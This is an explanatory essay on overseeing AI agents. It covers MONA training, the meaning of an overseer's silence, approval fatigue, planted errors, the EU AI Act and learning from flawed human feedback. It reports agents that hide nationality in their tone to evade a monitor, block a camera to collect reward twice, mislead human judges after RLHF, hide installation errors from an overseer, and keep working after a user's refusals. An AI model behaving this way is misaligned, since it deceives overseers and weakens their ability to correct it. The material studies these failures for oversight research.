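The agent with ordinary training learned to convey applicants' nationality through its tone without the monitor detecting it. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but was more doubtful about the same finances when the researchers made her English. Changing the nationality on the applications greatly reduced the agent's score, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. Under *MONA*, the agent achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality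 did not affect its score. The monitor mattered little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent with ordinary training still hid the information in its tone, probably because the model already tended not to mention nationality.

The third setting was a small simulated grid where an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block so that they could push both in and collect the reward twice. The *MONA* agent, which considered only the next step, didn't learn to do this. The approval came from a formula based on the intended behaviour. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to perform well, but there was still a planning distance at which it did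 so without obstructing the camera.

These experiments show that the method can work in settings built to provoke a particular failure. The language model tasks had only two steps each, and the approval came from models and formulas, so the experiments provide little evidence of how a person would cope with rating every step of a long task. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they would try better monitoring first.

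### Approval is only as good as the approver's foresight

An agent trained for approval will take a harmful step if the overseer expects it to turn out well. The clerk may approve the £4,200 payment because the paperwork is in order, and find out two weeks later that the supplier doesn't exist. *MONA* doesn't prevent this, because the whole mistake is a single step. In the programming task, an agent could cheat in one step by writing a program that returned the expected answer for each test. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, and combining *MONA* with other methods that help her judge them.

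An overseer's limited foresight also makes her reject good steps. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given it a low rating, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with *MONA* would find such moves difficult, if not impossible, to learn. In Go this would be a pure loss, since winning is exactly what the players want. In an office, a surprising step that earns a high reward may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in how the reward is calculated, and the overseer can't always tell which.

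The overseer could judge better by waiting to see what happens, but then the agent would again gain from influencing the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. A separate, unchanging copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval score. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the copy could detect it there.

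They order the options by how much approval depends on outcomes. The safest is to approve a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task herself, which limits the agent to plans she could carry out. They expect it will often be better for her to judge how useful a step would be if the agent carried on, without seeing what it does next. She could also delegate the judgement to a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. That adds foresight, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score. She would then approve the trick without knowing about it. If she waits for the real outcome and rewards the agent for that, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

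Researchers disagree about which risk is worse. In 2025, Liang and others proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they score an AI system's action, so that the system gains less by telling people what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal but think it will be safer in the long run to keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with flattery in other ways. As a compromise, the clerk could leave the score for the fraudulent payment unchanged but rate first payments to new suppliers lower from then on. Outcomes would still affect the agent's training, but only through her understanding of what went wrong.

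## When the overseer is not paying attention

Suppose the clerk's agent sends her a list of planned payments every afternoon and makes them the next morning unless she objects. On Tuesday the list includes £300 for a new supplier, and she doesn't reply. She may have read that line and agreed, or she may never have opened the list.

### What an agent can conclude from silence

Say the agent is 80% sure that its rule for new suppliers is right. If the rule is right, she never objects. If it is wrong, she objects to 80% of the wrong payments she looks at, since even attentive people miss some errors. If she looks at a share w of the payments, the chance that she stays silent about a wrong one is 1 − 0.8w. After one silence, the probability that the rule is right is therefore

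0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.8w)).

| How often she looks | Chance of silence if the payment is wrong | Agent's confidence after one silence | After ten silences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 20% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% of the time | 28% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% of the time | 84% | 83% | 96% |
| Never | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Either always or never, with equal probability | 60% | 87% | 89% |

In the last row, ten silences make it very unlikely that the rule is wrong while she is looking. But silence does nothing to exclude the possibility that the rule is wrong while she isn't looking, which had a starting probability of 10% (half of 20%). However long she stays silent, the agent's confidence in the rule can't rise above 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

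An agent could easily get this wrong. If it assumes that the clerk looks at a random half of the payments, it would be 99.8% sure of its rule after ten silences. But people don't skip things at random, and a clerk whose email program files the lists in a folder she never opens will miss all of them. If the agent stops listing a type of payment once it is 95% sure, four silences would be enough, and she would lose the chance to object without having seen a single list.

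In this example the overseer objects only to wrong payments, so the agent can learn from an objection however rarely she looks. It can learn from her silence only when a wrong rule would have led to a wrong payment. Rules A, B and C all pay small invoices from known suppliers, so her silence about those can't help the agent choose between the rules, even if she reads every line.

The agent could also record whether she opened the list. If opening it meant reading it, her silence would raise the agent's confidence to 95% when she had opened the list and leave it at 80% when she hadn't. But she might open the list and read only the total.

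### How learning methods treat silence

The human-gated method that Kelly and colleagues tested learns nothing from the periods when the expert lets the agent drive. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning from Interventions* that these periods also contain information. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that an expert who doesn't take over finds the agent's driving good enough. This is weaker than assuming the driving is right, because she may accept a wide turn that she wouldn't have made herself.

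The method gives each action a in each state s a cost, Q(s, a), and adjusts the costs to satisfy three kinds of condition as nearly as it can:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for actions that the expert let pass, where B is a fixed threshold.
- Q(s, a) > B for the agent's last few actions before she took over.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each action a that she took herself and every alternative a′.

The agent always picks the action with the lowest cost. After each round, the method adds the new data to the old and recalculates the costs. If the clerk let nine payments through and stopped the tenth, the nine would count as good enough and the tenth as bad.

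Spencer and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to stay within the good-enough region from yes-or-no data alone, such as a record of when someone pressed an emergency stop. They also show that an agent learning only from takeovers may recover well from trouble but be arbitrarily bad at avoiding it.

The researchers tested Expert Intervention Learning on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to drive down a hallway and round a sharp corner. In simulation, with a formula in place of the human expert, it needed less data than behaviour cloning, DAgger or the human-gated method. On the real car, with a human expert, the results were more mixed. The human-gated method learned to take the corner without collisions after 223 steps of expert control, while Expert Intervention Learning needed 311. But Expert Intervention Learning steered more smoothly, with a jerkiness score of 0.0135 against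 0.0217 (the expert scored 0.0114). The human-gated method had learned mostly from the expert's abrupt recoveries.

The human expert was told to intervene as consistently as possible, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an expert's attention wanders. In simulation, the agent didn't have enough to learn from when the expert was too tolerant. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors still need to be alert, and they left inconsistent experts for a later study.

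The three conditions do not account for inattention. If the expert misses a mistake because she is looking at her phone, the method labels it good enough, as if she had seen and accepted it. In the clerk's example, the method would assume that she looks at every payment and objects to every wrong one.

Even an attentive trainer may stay silent for opposite reasons, withholding a reward to signal failure or withholding a punishment to signal success, as Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) note in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*. Suppose a new clerk is 80% sure that she paid an invoice correctly, and her manager says nothing. If he praises 70% of her correct payments and criticises 10% of her wrong ones, she should now be only 57% sure, because he would probably have praised a correct payment. If he praises 10% and criticises 70%, she should be 92% sure.

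Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into two algorithms in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). The algorithms treat feedback as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy, rather than a number to maximise. User studies showed that people use a variety of strategies. In a simple task where each choice stands alone, both algorithms learned faster than ones that treated feedback as a number. *Learning Something from Nothing*, which reports further user studies, adds the condition that the trainer must be consistent. A trainer who sometimes withholds praise on purpose and sometimes gives none because they have left the room does not meet this condition.

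People may also notice a mistake and show no reaction. Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task*, asked 11 people to teach a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey. The robot made a deliberate mistake, and two researchers counted the teachers' nods, frowns, glances and similar responses on video. The teachers averaged about 32 responses each, but three hardly reacted at all, even to mistakes they reported when the robot asked whether it had danced correctly. A robot that relied on their reactions instead of asking would have learned the wrong dance. In early trials, some people had ignored mistakes on purpose to get on with the session.

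In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on what people said after each of its actions. A person and the model both saw ten abstract shapes, and the person described three to five of them until the model had selected exactly those. After each round of about 330 games, the original version of the model reread the conversations and labelled each action by the person's next response. The researchers instructed it to label an action positive if the person said something like "good" or "yes", or simply moved on to the next stage. They then retrained the model on the labelled actions. The most successful version, trained mostly on actions labelled positive, went from completing 31% of games to 82% over six rounds.

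Counting it as approval when people moved on worked well here, probably because the game gave them a reason to object. A single wrong shape would have stopped them from finishing. The clerk, however, can go on to the next invoice even if the agent paid the last one incorrectly. Chen and colleagues list switching to a different task as a possible sign that the model has failed, so the same behaviour can count for or against it. Their instructions told the model to lean towards a negative label when a response sounded neutral, and they excluded the last action of each game because nobody had said anything after it. These precautions kept the method from treating silence as praise. The writing assistant built by Gao and colleagues has no such precaution for drafts that the user sends without reading.

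### How closely people watch

To interpret silence, a developer needs to know how much attention overseers really pay. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Coding agents send such requests before they run a command, change a file or use an outside resource. Respondents could choose more than one answer to many of the questions:

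| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| They check the result once the agent has finished | 52.3% |
| They set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| They let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim permission requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
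| They approve requests by default | 20.6% |

Checking an agent's work afterwards is often good enough for code, because a developer can restore the earlier version, but it is less useful for payments, because a clerk may not get the money back.

The survey relied on people's own reports of their attention, and they may pay less attention than they say. In one part of the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but in another, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues think the survey probably underestimates the share who have become less careful. The respondents were volunteers, many of them from online communities and the researchers' own contacts, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

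Attention also varied with the request. About three-quarters of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. If the clerk reads every line over £1,000 and skips the rest, her silence about a £2,000 payment is good evidence that she approves, but her silence about a £300 payment is no evidence at all. An agent that assumed she paid average attention to both would give too little weight to her silence about the larger payment and too much to her silence about the smaller one.

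Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from real decisions, but it doesn't show how many were careless. If 93% of the prompts were for harmless actions, a perfectly careful user would also approve 93%. To measure inattention, a researcher has to know which requests a person should have refused.

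Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The agent sometimes overreached, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while it was running. Some may have read the requests and misjudged them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the approvals came from inattention or poor judgement.

The interviews suggest how overseers' attention declines. One practitioner had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests, which is known as approval fatigue. Another said that with three hours to deliver some code, he would let the agent generate it, test that it worked and ship it without reading it.

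Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines, so a tool shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user would want the same decision again. This is their interpretation of what people told them, and they did not test it by comparing tired and rested users. The logic of the clerk's example still supports it, because a clerk who would approve a payment whether or not it was right gives the agent no information by approving it. An agent that counts her clicks as evidence becomes more confident for no reason.

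### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to AI agents. They claim that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and that the design of current agents makes this worse.

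The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can examine them.
2. It repeatedly asks her to approve steps, most of which are routine, so she begins to decide quickly and from habit.
3. She also does less of the underlying work herself, and so loses some of the skill she needs to recognise a mistake.
4. When a serious mistake comes, she is poorly placed to catch it.

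Automation bias and anchoring add to the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with the agent's answer if they see it before forming their own.

An overseer also has less reason to check an agent's work when the agent is good. Suppose checking an invoice takes the clerk two minutes, so four hundred take about 13 hours a month. If the agent gets ten of them wrong and she catches 80%, she spends about 1.7 hours for each error she finds. If it improves and gets only two wrong, she spends 8.3 hours per error. She could reasonably decide to check less. Her silence would then be more common, but weaker evidence that the agent was right.

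Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this problem reinforce itself. A tired overseer approves plans that are short, fluent and confident. If developers treat her approvals as signs of success and train the agent on them, it learns to produce more plans of that kind, which are even easier to approve without thought. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever what she approves differs from what is correct. In the off-switch game, an agent gained nothing by deferring to someone who approves everything, but training on a tired overseer's approvals could also make the agent worse.

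This position paper includes no experiment on the loop or on the four steps as a whole. The evidence it cites for particular steps varies in strength and includes automation research that predates AI agents, developers' accounts of their own lapses, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it comes from tracking overseers of AI agents for months to see whether their oversight gets worse.

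Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it carries out a multi-step plan. That explains why agents are harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. The case that attention tends to fall is fairly strong, but the claim that overseeing agents does lasting damage to people's judgement is still a hypothesis.

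### Asking less often

If people can't attend to every request, an agent could send fewer. Suppose that ten of the clerk's four hundred invoices would lead to wrong payments, and that she catches 80% of the wrong payments she looks at. If the agent asks about all four hundred invoices and she looks at 20% of them, she catches 1.6 of the ten on average. If it asks about only forty and she looks at 90% of them, she catches 7.2 when all ten wrong payments are among the forty, and about 2.2 even if only three are. This assumes that she would look at a larger share of the requests if there were fewer, which seems likely but would need testing.

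The agent then has to choose the right forty. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues proposed in 2021, calls a human when the robot's situation is novel or the risk of failure is high. To judge the risk, it learns from experience to estimate how likely the robot is to reach its goal, and calls when the estimate falls below a threshold. The clerk's £4,200 invoice would probably count as novel, but an invoice with a familiar supplier's name and new bank details might not, if the agent doesn't look at bank details.

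In *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan show two ways such a gate can fail. They compared gates at four moments of a simulated drive. A gate that measured the agent's uncertainty was unlikely to call for help at a moment when the car was pointing in a dangerous direction. They explain that an agent's uncertainty can fall after a few visits to a dangerous place, even though the place is no safer. Another gate, which had learned to imitate people's decisions to take over, was likely to call for help at a safe moment, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

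Their own method, AGSA (agent-gated shared autonomy), trains the gate on a person's feedback. When the gate calls her, she does three things:

1. She says whether the situation really needed her.
2. She takes control for a fixed number of steps.
3. She says whether this stretch of driving was better than the last one she did.

The gate learns to make calls that earn good ratings over the long run. The driving agent gets a reward of −1 for its last action before each call and 0 for all its other actions. It doesn't copy the overseer, because her driving may be poor.

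Xue and colleagues tested this with students who didn't know the driving simulator, and added random delays to the controls to make their driving worse. The table compares AGSA with PVP and RLIF, in which the person watches all the time, and with the gate that imitates takeovers. Students rated how much they had to concentrate, with 5 as the maximum.

| Method | Steps that involved the person | Successful test drives | Concentration |
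|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 100% | 17% | 4.5 |
| RLIF | 100% | 19% | 4.7 |
| Gate that imitates takeovers | 47% | 0% | 2.0 |
| AGSA | 39.5% | 40% | 1.6 |

The students also reported less anxiety with AGSA than with PVP or RLIF. Most of that reduction probably came from not having to watch, because they reported nearly as little anxiety with the gate that imitates takeovers. The difference in success came from how well the agents learned. Even so, the best agent failed 60% of its test drives. It also had more collisions and departures from the road per drive than the RLIF agent (5.8 against 3.9), although it earned considerably more reward per drive.

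AGSA relies on accurate ratings, but the experiment can't show whether people would still rate carefully after months of calls, because sessions lasted at most thirty minutes and were followed by at least three hours of rest. AGSA also treats any action that doesn't lead to a call as acceptable, so a mistake that the gate misses has the same effect on training as one that an inattentive expert misses in Expert Intervention Learning. The person no longer has to be alert at every moment, but someone still has to check for mistakes that the gate misses.

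Another way to reduce requests is to let people set standing rules. But in Yan's experiment, according to Salerno and colleagues, rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either asking them about each action or having a model review the actions automatically. When participants could choose what the agent should do in a given type of case, they mostly chose "ask", which brought the requests back.

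Restricting what the agent can reach may work better, because it requires no attention while the agent is acting. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Several interviewees also paid less attention in such environments, which is reasonable only if the limits hold and cover the relevant harm. For example, a payment cap at the clerk's bank wouldn't stop the agent from sending a small payment to a fraudster.

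An agent may make fewer requests even when something is wrong. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. He felt that it had found a way round his refusals, but he couldn't tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits he had set. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let a user say whether she is refusing one action or a whole approach. Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. The clerk might find it easier to notice two payments for the same delivery in a weekly list than in two separate requests.

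### Keeping the overseer alert, and finding out whether she is

Mitchell and colleagues also propose making approval harder in a few important cases. Before making a large payment, an agent could ask the clerk, "What assumption does this approval rest on?" She might answer that the supplier is genuine, realise she hasn't checked, and phone them. Her answer would also help a learning agent, since a reason shows more than a click does about which other cases the approval covers.

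In a stronger version, the overseer records her own decision before she sees the agent's, so that the agent's answer can't influence her. The clerk could do this for twenty invoices a month, which would help keep her in practice and show how often she and the agent disagree.

These proposals draw on research about other kinds of automated advice, and Mitchell and colleagues don't test them on people who oversee agents. They mention early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. Overseers can also start giving reasons out of habit. Spending thirty seconds explaining each of four hundred approvals would take the clerk more than three hours a month, and she would probably soon start pasting in "matches order".

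To find out whether an overseer is looking, a company can plant known errors and count how many she catches. It would have to make sure the planted errors never take effect, which in the clerk's case means removing the false invoices before the agent pays anything. The fraction she catches estimates her detection rate, which was missing from the calculation about silence. If she catches seven of ten planted errors, one silence should raise the agent's confidence from 80% to about 93%, but only to about 83% if she catches two. Ten errors give only a rough estimate, since someone who catches none of them could still have a true detection rate of up to about 26%.

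The planted errors must also resemble real ones. A clerk who spots every planted invoice for £1 million may still miss a changed account number. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when someone needs a break, a change of task or more training. They would also monitor signs such as reviews getting shorter while approval rates stay the same, and reviewers no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without paying more attention. For example, a clerk who knows that her employer times her reviews could leave each invoice open for longer without checking it more carefully.

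### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The system must also enable them to stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

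People who know about automation bias can still be affected by it. If a developer put a warning above the "approve" button, the clerk could stop noticing it within a week. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at every decision. Planting errors for overseers to catch would be one way to check, though Article 14 doesn't mention it.

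The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or choosing job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list, so Article 14 would probably not cover the clerk's agent even after those dates.

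## When the overseer cannot judge the work

Planted errors show whether the clerk is paying attention, but she may check a payment carefully and still not know whether it is right. An attentive overseer may lack the skill to do the task, the knowledge to judge it, or a full view of what happened.

Once a month, the clerk compares a supplier's statement with the firm's own records. She isn't good at this and often pays duplicate invoices. An agent trained to imitate recordings of her work learns to pay them too. But she can see at the end whether the two totals agree, so she can tell a good reconciliation from a bad one.

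An overseer who doesn't know tax law can reward the wrong answer. For example, an agent drafts two ways of taxing a foreign supplier's invoice. The correct draft comes with a one-line note, and the wrong one comes with a fluent paragraph about the regulations. The overseer picks the wrong draft because its explanation is more convincing, and her choice trains the agent to write fluent explanations even when the tax treatment is wrong.

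On another day, the agent tries to make ten payments, the bank rejects one, and the agent sends her a summary listing only the nine that went through. She would recognise the failure if she saw it, but she rates the tidy summary highly, and the agent learns to leave failures out. More training in accounts wouldn't help her notice the missing payment, just as a longer summary wouldn't teach her the tax rules.

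### Learning from a teacher who performs badly

The usual way to allow for a teacher's mistakes is the noisily rational model, which assumes that the probability of the teacher choosing an action is proportional to exp Q, where Q is the action's value. Suppose a clerk holds eight of ten duplicate invoices and pays the other two. The agent infers that holding is better than paying by about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 8/2). Because it treats the two payments as mistakes, it can do better than the clerk by holding all ten.

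If she holds only three of ten, the same formula gives −0.85. The agent concludes that she prefers to pay duplicates and pays all ten, which is worse than copying her.

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) describe a basic flaw in inverse reinforcement learning. Its algorithms look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, which ties the agent's performance to the teacher's. Their method, T-REX, instead looks for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

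The teacher ranks her recordings from worst to best. A neural network then learns to assign each state a reward so that better recordings have higher total rewards. It trains on thousands of short pieces cut from the recordings, using the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then finds a policy that maximises the learned reward. Any two recordings with different ranks rule out the reward function that is zero everywhere, which unranked demonstrations cannot do, however many there are.

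Suppose the clerk records three reconciliations that leave £900, £400 and £100 unexplained, and ranks them from worst to best in that order. The agent can infer that a smaller unexplained sum is better and aim for zero, which she has never achieved. This works only if she can rank work that she can't do well, and if the quality that separates her better attempts from her worse ones is still what she wants when the agent goes beyond her best. If her third attempt was also the quickest, the agent might learn to value speed instead, and finish in ten seconds with nothing reconciled.

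Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero it scored 0, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235.

Some agents succeeded without learning the goal. In Q*bert, the learned reward was a poor predictor of scores in good play, but the agent happened to find a trick, absent from the demonstrations, that it could repeat to score points. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long, close games, but the agent still did slightly better than its demonstrators, who had lost heavily.

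Most of these experiments ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. In one that did not, Brown and colleagues paid online workers to watch pairs of videos and say which showed better play. Even after combining six answers for each pair and discarding ties, the rankings were only 63% to 88% accurate, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. With recordings of human novices, ranked by true score, it beat the best novice in three of five games.

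### People who check and still miss the fault

An overseer can judge an agent's play in a game by the score, and can easily recognise a backflip. Office work often has no such clear sign of success, so the overseer has to decide what to test. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how people make that decision with a coding agent.

The 36 participants each used the agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two more, it had a visible defect, which made the compulsory automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. On the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

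They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of tasks could have given a very different average.

The task with the 75% rate is similar to the clerk's work. The agent had to add up a member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled items, but its code ignored refunds. A test with a £50 charge and a £50 refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Running the supplied example again would not reveal it, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge.

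Few participants simply accepted the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory ones | 65 |
| Tested a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

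(Participants fixed the other two defects without such a test.)

The largest loss came at the second step. In 23 tasks, people made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. Five people tested a real risk unrelated to the defect. Another five had output on the screen that revealed the defect but didn't understand what it meant.

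Skill seems to explain part of this. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Effort mattered too, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. One participant said he would have checked more if the task had felt serious. The results therefore don't clearly distinguish participants who couldn't find a defect from those who didn't think it was worth the effort.

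Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones. Participants then saw how their first three solutions had done, but their confidence matched their results no better in the second round.

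A likely reason is that a check that finds no errors looks the same whether the code is right or the check is the wrong one. One participant said he ran the tests, saw them pass and assumed the solution was correct. Seeing a cancelled charge come out right would reassure the clerk just as much.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones, but a rating was of little use unless it differed from that person's usual rating. A developer who trained an agent only on confident approvals would keep most of the mistaken ones. Asking whether the overseer had checked more carefully than usual might filter out more of the mistaken approvals, although Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test that.

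Participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They chose more relevant tests and read the results better, though they didn't check more often. A visible failure may also have helped for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1-in-11 result came from only six people, so the researchers treat the difference as suggestive.

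### Training an agent to look right

If people approve faulty work that looks good, training on their approval could produce more of it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs.

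The rewards stood in for human ratings. For the stories, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests. The researchers then asked people to judge work the models had produced before and after training. The judges had three minutes for an answer about a story, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for a program.

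| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | How often people judged wrongly, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely improved. After the models were trained with the first reward, people choosing between the two answers did worse than chance. The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people thought of.

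Later work casts doubt on what caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the original code and found that the reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training was given stories cut to about a tenth of their usual length. GPT-4o, asked to compare the cut and full versions, judged that 86 to 88% of the cut stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can't learn to be right, so it can raise its reward only by being persuasive.

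They repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, using a newer model, the full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it may not explain everything that went wrong in the first experiment.

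Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human ratings or the training with the other story reward, and made only small checks of the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short. They accept that optimising for human approval can lead a system to mislead people, but they dispute the size of the effect and whether the set-up is standard. The original author they contacted replied that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

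The human results still show that people can be persuaded to approve errors. But the training is better evidence about a judge who can't see the facts than about one who sees them and judges badly.

### Rating work from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what an agent learns from an overseer who cannot see everything it does. In the paper's model, the agent knows everything that happens, but the overseer sees only a log. Different runs can produce the same log, so she estimates a run's value by averaging over all the runs that could have produced its log, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. She then chooses between logs as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but uses these averages instead of the true totals. Ordinary training assumes that she saw everything, so it treats the averages as the true values of the runs. With enough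 comparisons, the agent learns to maximise how good its runs look to her.

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second program, CUDA. The driver is worth 1. CUDA adds 10 if the installation succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure subtracts 6 because the overseer dislikes hidden errors. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped after installing it or hid a failed CUDA installation. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the overseer thinks the two explanations are equally likely.

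| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average value | How it looks to her on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and reports any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The overseer gives a hidden failure an expected score of −2, because she thinks it is equally likely to be a sensible stop (1) or a concealed disaster (−5). She gives a reported failure −4, so the agent learns to hide its errors. In this example, hiding scores higher than reporting until she thinks the probability of a concealed disaster is above 5/6, or about 83%.

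Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent makes its work look better to the overseer and increases how much she overestimates it. The definition concerns only how the agent's policy affects her estimates, so an agent can meet it without ever planning to deceive anyone.

More suspicion can cause the opposite failure. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1. If the overseer is 90% sure that a short log means a hidden error, she values stopping at −4.4 and an honest attempt that will probably fail at −2.5, so the agent learns to make the attempt. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The agent gives up real value so that the overseer doesn't underestimate its work. In the clerk's office, the agent might attach twenty pages of screenshots to each payment because its overseer distrusts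 short reports.

They prove that when the overseer's view leads training to choose a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these failures compared with a best policy that doesn't look best to her. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same log entry. It also assumes that she weighs her beliefs sensibly and is noisy only in her choices, so real raters could do worse.

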